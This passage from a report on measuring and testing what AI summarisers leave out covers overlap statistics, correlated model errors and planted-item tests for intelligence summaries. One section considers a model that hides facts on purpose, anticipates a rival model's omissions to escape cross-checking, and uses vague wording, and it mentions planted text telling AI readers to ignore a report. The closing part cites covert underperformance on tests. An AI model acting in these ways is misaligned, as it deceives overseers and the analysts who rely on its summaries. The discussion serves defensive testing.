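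Independent choices would have produced an average overlap of about 17 × 16 ÷ 20 = 13.6 items, not 15, and 3 × 4 ÷ 20 = 0.6 items missed by both models, not two. Shared preferences would produce this pattern, but a single pair of summaries can't prove that the models are related, since independent models would miss two or more of the same items about 9% of the time.

A rearranged formula makes the bias easier to see:

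items missing from both ≈ items only in the first × items only in the second ÷ items in both

Here the estimated number of missing items is 2 × 1 ÷ 15, or 0.13. When two models tend to select the same facts, fewer items appear in just one summary, and more appear in both or in neither. The editor can't see the items missing from both summaries, only a large overlap and few differences, so the formula gives a low estimate. If the second summary had contained the same 17 items as the first, the estimated total would have been 17 × 17 ÷ 17 = 17, implying that nothing was missing.

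This can happen even if the models have nothing in common. Any summariser would mention that a brigade has left its barracks, and many would leave out a supply report. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the two-list method: a population that doesn't change, an equal chance of capture for every member, independent lists and no matching errors. Only the first is certain to hold in the border case. If the software failed to pair two of the 15 shared items, the estimate would rise to 17 × 16 ÷ 13 = 20.9, which is close to the true number only by chance.

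More summaries help, though two or three are not enough. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* compared several estimators on inspections of software documents. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because two alone can't show how much they depend on each other. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies capture-recapture to samples from language models, notes that its estimates cover only what that sampling process has yet to draw. However many machine summaries are compared, the estimate leaves out any fact that no model would ever pick. An agency therefore shouldn't stop looking because the estimate of missing facts is low,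 though a high estimate is a reasonable reason to continue.

### Whether models pick the same facts

Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models on medical trial abstracts, sections of research papers and meeting transcripts. Each model wrote summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. A model with less room should drop the least important content first, so the short summaries show what it ranks highest. Software recorded which of thousands of small claims each summary contained.

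Five runs of the same model mostly included the same claims, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.75 to 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Different models also chose broadly similar claims, and two models from the same family did not consistently agree more than two from different families. Buying the second model from another company may therefore add less variety than an agency hopes.

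The models' choices matched people's much less well. The researchers asked 18 specialists to rate how important it was for a summary to answer particular questions. The rank correlation between those ratings and what the models' summaries covered averaged 0.24, barely above the 0.22 for a baseline that selected content at random. Three physicians rated the importance of statistically significant results 5 out of 5, but the summaries' coverage of them scored 2.5 on the same scale. The physicians rated the studies' recommendations 2.0, while the summaries' coverage of them scored 4.6.

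The specialists rated questions rather than writing summaries, and they disagreed with each other, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.60 depending on the field. The models were also old, such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study covers newer models and compares them with people on the same scale. The researchers used 2,523 sets of passages that readers had highlighted in 120 web documents for their own purposes. Two models shared 8.7 of 14 sentences, while two readers shared 4.1. Much of this overlap arises because both models and readers favour sentences of a certain length or position. After the researchers subtracted that part, the models shared 2.8 sentences and the readers 0.6.

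GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 are more alike than most pairs of models. Across all 153 pairs of the 18 models tested, the median agreement was 2.3 times the agreement between two readers. The smallest models agreed with one another no more than readers did. Agreement was about three times as high between two models from 2026 as between two from 2024, but the newer models were also more often large and closed, so age may not be the cause.

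There are good reasons to be cautious about the exact multiples. Only the models had instructions. The researchers also compared each model's top choices with a random selection from each reader's marks. When they treated both the same way, the gap between the two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, and the readers halved. One of the two researchers also operates the highlighting platform. Still, these problems don't easily explain why the two models agreed more than readers did on 79 of 90 documents.

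### Whether models make the same mistakes

Two models that tend to select the same facts could still make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions, using answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On the second, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for models having the same developer.

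Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a measure that removes agreement due to accuracy alone. In its simplest form, it is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two border summaries both include 15 of the 20 items and both omit two, so observed agreement is 17/20, or 0.85. One summary includes 85% of the items and the other 80%, so chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.71. κ is therefore 0.14 ÷ 0.29, or 0.48, where 0 would mean independent choices. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that κ rose as the models became more capable.

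Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The omissions in the two invented border summaries have a correlation of 0.49, so that example is not pessimistic.

Hossain and colleagues convert such a correlation, ρ, into an effective number of independent judges:

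effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 count as about 1.4 independent judges (3 ÷ 2.12). Whether models came from the same developer again made little difference. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies and at 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google.

None of these three studies measured omissions from summaries. Leaving out an important fact is a different kind of error from choosing a wrong answer, and models may share omissions more often or less often than they share wrong answers. But an agency that wants to treat two models as independent would now need evidence that they are.

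### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers made the same assumption about people decades ago. In multi-version programming, separate teams write the same program, expecting that their mistakes will differ. Airbus used two such programs to control the wing flaps and slats of the A310. The system disconnected if their outputs differed too much, which protected the aircraft against any mistake that only one program made.

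Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

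The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when about 126 would be expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 180 degrees or zero. More than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working independently make mistakes in the same places. Two summarisers could likewise both omit a supply report that is easy to overlook.

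The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming objected to it, and the researchers complain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics misdescribed their work. The researchers thought the method might still improve reliability, but by less than the theory predicted.

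### A second run or a second developer

An agency could save money by running one model twice. Repeated runs do vary, as ChatGPT-4's medical notes showed. Two further studies help compare a second run with a second model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate quantities, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast events. The first row of the table gives agreement beyond position and length, and the other two give correlations between errors, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

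| Task | One model, two runs | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sentences (Nakayashiki and Watanabe) | 0.272 | 0.203 | 0.040 |
| Estimating quantities (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*) | 0.91 | 0.59 | not measured |
| Forecasting events (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | not measured | 0.77 | 0.1–0.3 |

Comparing summaries from different models is better than rerunning the same model, though a second model is not a close substitute for a second person. By the formula for the effective number, 30 estimates from one small model count as 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 from different models count as 1.65. Running the same summariser many times mostly removes chance variation and does not recover content that every run omits.

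A second run of the same model may also be less useful than it used to be. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's test, agreement between runs of GPT-4o was only 0.101, half the agreement between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. An agency that found repeated runs helpful in 2024 should test them again.

Anyone comparing summaries should also check that the two products use different models. Kim and colleagues found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

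### Making the summaries less alike

Rewording the prompt barely changes which sentences a model selects. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe paraphrased the instruction, GPT-5.4 kept 91% of its agreement with itself. When they changed the goal from picking the most important sentences to predicting what a reader would mark, it kept 39%. Part of that drop may reflect worse choices, since the model's selections also matched real readers' slightly less well. Even so, an agency would do better to give the models different tasks than to reword the same one. One model could write for a minister who must decide whether to mobilise. The other could write for a logistics officer who wants to know what each unit is carrying, which would make it much more likely to mention ammunition.

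Asking for a different format has a smaller effect. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications, either twice in one language or once in each of two languages. The second method lowered the rate of identical errors from 25.2% to 21.9% on one set of tasks and from 10.1% to 5.7% on another.

Adding a weaker model may help more than adding another strong one. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so their summaries would presumably add many trivial or false claims for the editor to reject. Although weaker models can harm a majority vote (the mixed group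 was slightly less accurate than the three best models alone), a search for omissions needs only one model to mention the missing fact.

The agency could also have a model summarise the reports in four batches of 50, so that the ammunition report competes for space with 49 others instead of 199. This could plausibly help but is untested, and each batch would need a short briefing on the troop movements to show why ammunition matters. Capture-recapture would also stop working, because two models that read different reports can't both find a fact that appears in only one.

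Another option is to give up independence by showing the second model the first summary's main judgement, that the movements are an exercise, and having it list every report that fits an attack better. This should direct its attention to the kind of fact that a general summary leaves out. It will also produce weak objections, because a model told to find contrary evidence will usually return something. The experiment with changed goals is the nearest evidence that such an assignment would change what the model selects, but it didn't test whether the new selection includes more of what matters.

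The best-supported remedy is to have a person write one of the summaries. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine attempts to pick out relevant studies for a literature review, some by people and some by models. Of the 316 relevant records, seven were found in only one attempt, and in each case that attempt was by people. The comparison could not count relevant records that every attempt missed. In another review, *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a consensus of two models missed 4 of 38 relevant studies, about as many as a single model did. Human selections recovered all four. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that both people and model judges rated human summaries as more informative than those of five models.

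Few daily summaries will be important enough to justify having an analyst read all 200 reports. A quicker alternative is to ask an analyst who already follows the border to list the ten most important facts before seeing either machine summary, then compare the list with both.

### If one model is hiding something

If the first model left out the ammunition deliberately, a second model without that aim might include it, and the fact would then go straight onto the editor's list. The second border summary includes 80% of the key items, whereas a random sample of 30 uncited reports has a 19% chance of including any particular one. But the 80% is an average, and a second summary is less likely to include an inconspicuous fact.

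Models tend to choose similar facts, so a model with information about the comparison could predict what the other would leave out and hide only facts of that kind. It could also obscure a fact with vague wording that the software still matches to the other summary's clear statement. For this reason, neither summarising model should do the matching or see the other's text.

Two copies of one model might hide the same fact without communicating, since they would have the same aim and the same information. Models from different developers are a better safeguard against this than the correlations above suggest, because those correlations come from ordinary mistakes, not hidden aims. Using models from different developers would help less if an adversary planted text in one report telling AI systems to ignore another report, because both models would read the same instruction.

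The comparison takes little enough compute that the agency can run it on every summary and count what each model leaves out that the other includes. If one model's omissions keep favouring the same conclusion, the agency can investigate.

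## Planting known items to test summarisers and reviewers

Comparing two machine summaries does not show how many facts both left out. Testers can avoid this problem by planting a fact, because they then know what to look for. To test a summariser, they insert a key item into a copy of the source reports and check whether the summary includes it. To test reviewers, they remove an item from a finished summary and check whether anyone notices, as Fox and colleagues did when they tested model judges on 298 medical notes with a fact removed. A summariser test needs a new summary for every planted item, whereas Karkehabadi and colleagues replace a fact in the source and keep the summary fixed.

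### How Summary of a Haystack worked

In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) planted facts across collections of documents. They had language models generate ten collections of about 100 documents each, half of them conversations and half news articles. Each collection had one topic, such as students preparing for an exam, and about nine subtopics, such as coping with stress. For each subtopic, a model wrote several facts that mentioned a number, a date or a name, for a total of about 62 facts per collection. The researchers then had a model write each document around a random set of these facts, and checked that every fact appeared in at least five documents.

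The summariser received a question about one subtopic and the number of bullet points to write. It also had to cite the documents behind each point. The researchers scored the coverage of each planted fact out of 100, with half marks for partial coverage. For each covered fact, they scored the citations as well:

citation score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of cited documents that contain the fact, and recall is the share of fact-containing documents that the summary cites. A joint score multiplies each fact's coverage by its citation score and averages the results.

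Laban and colleagues illustrate this with three facts about exam stress. The summary fully covered the first, a method of studying for 25 minutes and resting for five, but cited only one of the five correct documents, plus a wrong one, for a citation score of 29. It mentioned the second, a meditation app, but omitted that a student used it for 15 minutes each morning, so that fact scored 50 for coverage and 73 for citations. It left out the third, about breathing exercises. Coverage was therefore (100 + 50 + 0) ÷ 3 = 50, and the joint score was (29 + 36.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 22.

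People needed about four minutes to mark a summary. Marking 200 summaries cost $325 by hand and $6.90 with GPT-4o. The model's coverage marks correlated at 0.72 with the human ones, close to the 0.77 between human markers.

When the models received a whole collection, Claude 3 Opus had the highest coverage at 76%, and GPT-4o reached 66%. Poor citation limited their joint scores to 18 and 11. Two people also wrote ten of the summaries using only the relevant documents, taking up to two hours each. They covered 74.5% of the facts, while Claude 3 Opus covered 81.4% when it too received only the most relevant documents. So even in 2024, the best model included planted facts about as well as people did, although people cited their sources much better.

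These models are now obsolete, and the test was easier than it looks. In one version, the researchers kept only about a sixth of each collection, chosen at random, and Claude 3 Opus still covered 56.5% of the facts. A fact that appears in five documents has a 58% chance of remaining after such a cut, compared with 16% for a fact that appears in one. Each key item in the border case appears in only one report. The border summariser is also not given a question naming the subject or any hint about how many facts to look for.

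As in the TREC tests, longer summaries tend to score higher. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reports this effect after reusing the 92 tasks with smaller collections. Laban and colleagues fixed the number of bullet points but not their length.

### Position, repetition and the size of the pile

Laban and colleagues also tested whether the order of the documents mattered. The table gives joint scores for three models that received a full collection.

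| Model | Relevant documents first | Relevant documents last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.8 | 24.1 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20.4 | 28.0 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1 | 38.9 | 37.9 |

The researchers interpret this as a preference for one end of the input. But all three models did better when the relevant documents were together at either end than when they were scattered, so some of the gain may come from grouping them. Because the joint score also includes citations, the table doesn't show how much coverage changed.

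Position affects current models much less when they answer questions. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) hid one document containing the answer among 20 and moved it between five positions. GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions in English, and by an average of 2.2 points across four languages. The average for the very small Qwen3-1.7B was 8.0 points. Some large models were less stable in Arabic, where DeepSeek-V4's gap was 6.2 points, against 2.7 in English. An agency with many foreign-language reports should therefore test each language separately.

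A fact's position in a document could still matter more in summarising than in question answering, because a summariser has to pick out the fact without a question telling it what to look for. In *MGAL* (2026), models were still least accurate in the middle of long documents on word-level and paragraph-level tasks. Most did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence, but the researchers attribute this to superficial cues.

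The order of groups of sources may matter too. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an earlier experiment on tweets sorted by dialect, in which summaries could favour whichever group came first. An agency that always lists intercepts before agent reports could similarly get summaries that favour the intercepts.

The evidence is mixed on whether summarisers cover more when given fewer documents. When Laban and colleagues cut each collection down to its most relevant documents, GPT-4o's coverage rose from 66% to 77% and Claude 3 Opus's from 76% to 81%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 70% to 68%.

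Repetition can also work against a planted fact if other reports repeat a claim that contradicts it. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting information from sources such as a civil registry and a social media user. Repeating the user's claim made models more likely to accept it, even though the repetition added no new source. Telling Google's Gemma models to consider credibility and repetition weakened this effect but didn't remove it. In the border case, many reports might repeat the defence ministry's statement that the movements are an exercise, while only one untested agent mentions live ammunition. Testers should therefore vary how often the planted item and the contrary claim each appear.

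The effects of an item's rarity and its position are hard to separate in natural documents. *Gavel* (2026), a test of court-case summaries, found that models had trouble with rare items such as settlement terms, which appeared in only eight of 100 cases. Those items also tended to come near the end of the file, so a low score could be due to rarity, position or both. Testers who plant their own items can put a rare fact at the beginning and a common one at the end.

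### What newer models still miss

Later tests made the planted facts harder to find, though none of those described here repeats the Haystack test on late-2026 models. *DRBench* (2025) scattered facts through the emails, chats, spreadsheets and slides of invented companies, alongside irrelevant decoys, then asked AI systems for reports on business questions. The best system, OpenAI's Deep Research with GPT-5, included only 42% of the expected facts even when it received all the files directly. It left out 97% of the decoys. A model judge rated its reports 9.3 out of 10 for quality, with completeness as one of six criteria, so an agency that relied on such ratings could easily approve a summariser that misses most of the planted facts.

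The 42% partly reflects strict marking. One report, written with Llama 3.1, correctly stated that 85% of a shop's transactions were linked to loyalty accounts, but scored zero for that fact because it omitted the date. Some of the expected facts were also on the public web, where the researchers' own agents failed to find them.

A September 2026 test shows that difficulty depends heavily on the kind of fact. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a financial company with 3,506 recorded calls, 3,000 support tickets and thousands of other records. They first asked 27 questions for which the question or a company document stated every rule needed to work out the answer. When able to run code, the four strongest models each answered 22 to 25 of them correctly.

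The researchers then added eight questions for which the obvious record gave the wrong answer. One asked what discount a customer was owed for poor service. The contract record showed zero, but a salesperson had promised on a recorded call to take off five percentage points for each month in which the customer opened an urgent ticket, up to 15. To answer correctly, an AI agent had to find that remark and check the dates of the tickets.

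The best agent was right in 18 of 24 attempts, and four of the six models were right at most six times. On the two hardest questions, which required choosing among several similar records, the agents together were right once in 84 attempts. The ammunition report in the border case is similarly easy to mistake for a routine one. Summarising may be harder still, because these agents at least had a question to direct their search.

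Some kinds of content are also more likely to disappear from a summary. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that summarise their own work when they run out of room and then continue from the summary alone. The agents had to rebuild two existing programs without copying the original, using the internet or submitting unoriginal work. These three rules acted as planted items because they appeared only in the text that the agents were summarising. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary, and about two were missing after the tenth.

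In records of real programming sessions, the summaries dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Programming notes written for oneself differ from a briefing for a minister, but a caveat in an intelligence report plays a similar role to a prohibition, since it limits what the reader may conclude from the main content. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) likewise argues that compression discards exact numbers and exceptions first. Agencies that build weekly summaries from daily ones should test the whole chain, because each round of summarising can lose caveats.

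### How many planted items are enough

Suppose testers plant one item in each of 20 copies of the border reports, and all 20 summaries carry their item. This doesn't show that the summariser never misses such items. If its true miss rate is p, the chance that it carries all n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still compatible with a perfect result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

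(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 20 items, p is 13.9%, so the summariser could still be missing almost one item in seven. With 60 items, it is 4.9%. A single miss raises the limit considerably:

| Items planted | Highest plausible miss rate, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate, one missed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Each item needs its own copy of the reports because the calculation assumes that the items are independent. Twenty items in one copy would compete for space in the summary, and one bad run could lose several of them. If the results within a summary had a correlation of just 0.1, 60 items spread over three summaries would count as 60 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.1), or about 21 independent items. The limit after a perfect result would then be about 13% instead of 4.9%.

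The limit also applies only to items like the ones planted. Including a conspicuous item, such as a brigade's departure from its barracks, shows that the model processed the report, but not that it would identify a subtle one as important. A summariser that misses 1% of conspicuous items and 40% of subtle ones would have a 55% chance of including all 60 items in a test that used only conspicuous ones.

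Adding a few subtle items to the test hardly helps. If the summariser included 55 conspicuous items and five subtle ones, the limit for all 60 would be 4.9%, but the limit for the subtle ones alone would be 45%. An agency that wants a 5% limit for subtle items has to plant about 60 of them.

### Whether reviewers notice what is missing

An agency might accept a summariser that misses some items if its reviewers could be relied on to catch them. Biro and colleagues tested reviewers in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions.

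Each of the four faulty drafts got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians (13 to 15, according to the medical reference service epocrates). On average, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use.

Four faulty drafts are too few to tell whether omissions are harder to catch than false statements, and all the physicians worked for one hospital system. Still, their task was easier than reviewing the border summary, because a patient's message is much shorter than 200 reports.

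If a summariser missed 15% of key items, as in the border case, and reviewers restored 30% of those, the reader would still lack 10.5% of the key items (0.15 × 0.70). The loss would probably be greater for subtle items, because reviewers may overlook the same routine-looking facts that the model omits.

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airports have long used planted items to test the officers who review X-ray images of passengers' bags. During normal work, software adds stored images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-ray images, a practice called threat image projection, and records whether the officer notices. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum score have to retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

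Officers at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the false weapons, and earlier studies reported between 80% and 90%. These rates are far higher than the physicians', but airport officers know what kinds of object to look for and have the whole bag on one screen.

The scores may also be too high, because some of the images look fake. Fifty-one officers rated 600 of them, and 34% showed a technical flaw, such as a weapon that appeared to pass through another object, or an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the images with the weapon among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the weapon in a bag. An officer could score well on the bad images by learning to spot poor editing. Intelligence reviewers could likewise detect a deleted sentence if the deletion left a clumsy transition.

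There are good reasons to think the practice also improves detection. People are more likely to miss targets when they are rare, and the false weapons make targets more common. They also give officers regular feedback, which has improved motivation and performance in other settings. But Riz à Porta and colleagues measured how realistic the false images were, not whether officers caught more real weapons as a result. Showing that would require comparing officers who work with and without the images, using separate test bags that look the same to both groups.

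The study also suggests a way to make scores fairer. The researchers estimated the difficulty of each false weapon from how often the airport's officers had missed it over a year, in which every weapon appeared at least 29 times. An agency could rate its planted omissions the same way, so that reviewers wouldn't look better just because they got easier ones.

### Designing a test for intelligence summaries

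Realistic items are easiest to find in past cases. Testers could take a report whose importance became clear only later, change the names and places, and ask an analyst who knows the source to check the wording. They should also look for real reports that contradict the altered one or would normally refer to it. Laban and colleagues generated their documents independently, without cross-references, but a report on reserve units would usually connect with others.

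Each item should come in versions that differ in prominence. For the live ammunition, they might look like this:

| Feature | Conspicuous version | Subtle version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | States that reserve units have drawn live ammunition | Lists the stock number for live rounds among other supplies |
| Place | First sentence of the report | Last paragraph of a report on winter clothing |
| Repetition | Six reports | One report |
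| Contrary claims | None | Several reports call the movements an exercise |

These features can be combined in 16 ways. With eight copies of each combination, the agency would have 128 summaries and could compare 64 conspicuous versions with 64 subtle ones on any one feature. To establish a limit of about 5% for the hardest combination, it would still need around 60 copies of that combination.

Every copy with a planted item needs a matched control: the same set of reports with a harmless fact in the same place, such as blank ammunition instead of live. If the marker finds the live ammunition in both summaries, the marking is too lenient. Testers can also compare the rest of the two summaries to see whether the planted item pushed out something else. Because summaries vary from run to run, testers should repeat each pair several times before concluding that it did.

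All versions should be marked by the same rule. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) notes that some of Gemini 3.1 Pro's fluent summaries scored low on coverage because they were short and abstract. Comparisons between positions remained valid, since the same rule applied to every position.

When testing reviewers, testers need to mix in complete summaries as controls to measure the false-alarm rate. Reviewers should also have to name the missing fact, because flagging a summary for the wrong reason wouldn't restore it. Before the test, someone has to remove every mention of the fact from the altered summary and check that the text still reads naturally.

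A test should follow the agency's normal process as closely as possible, including the filter, the order of the reports and any later summary of the summaries. Inserting an item after the filter leaves the filter untested. The agency should also keep the items out of any material used to train the summariser, since a model could learn to include those facts without getting better at finding others. The results may still mislead if a model recognises a test or covertly does worse work, as OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026).

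An invented report that reserve units have drawn live ammunition could contribute to a real war if it reached a minister. Testers should therefore work on a separate copy of the reporting, on a system with no connection to the agency's databases, search tools or distribution lists. The summariser must not carry any memory from the test into live work. Every invented report should have a label in its file record, outside the text that the model reads. It should also contain a distinctive but natural phrase that staff can later search for in the live systems to find any leak. Using reports from a past crisis adds some protection, because a leaked item would have an old date.

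Removing an item from a summary creates a different risk, because the incomplete version might be sent out. An agency could still put altered summaries into reviewers' ordinary queue, as airports do with false weapons in baggage screening, if the software can release only the intact version. Any other corrections the reviewer made would then have to be copied into the intact version. This takes time, so urgent warnings should be exempt from these tests.
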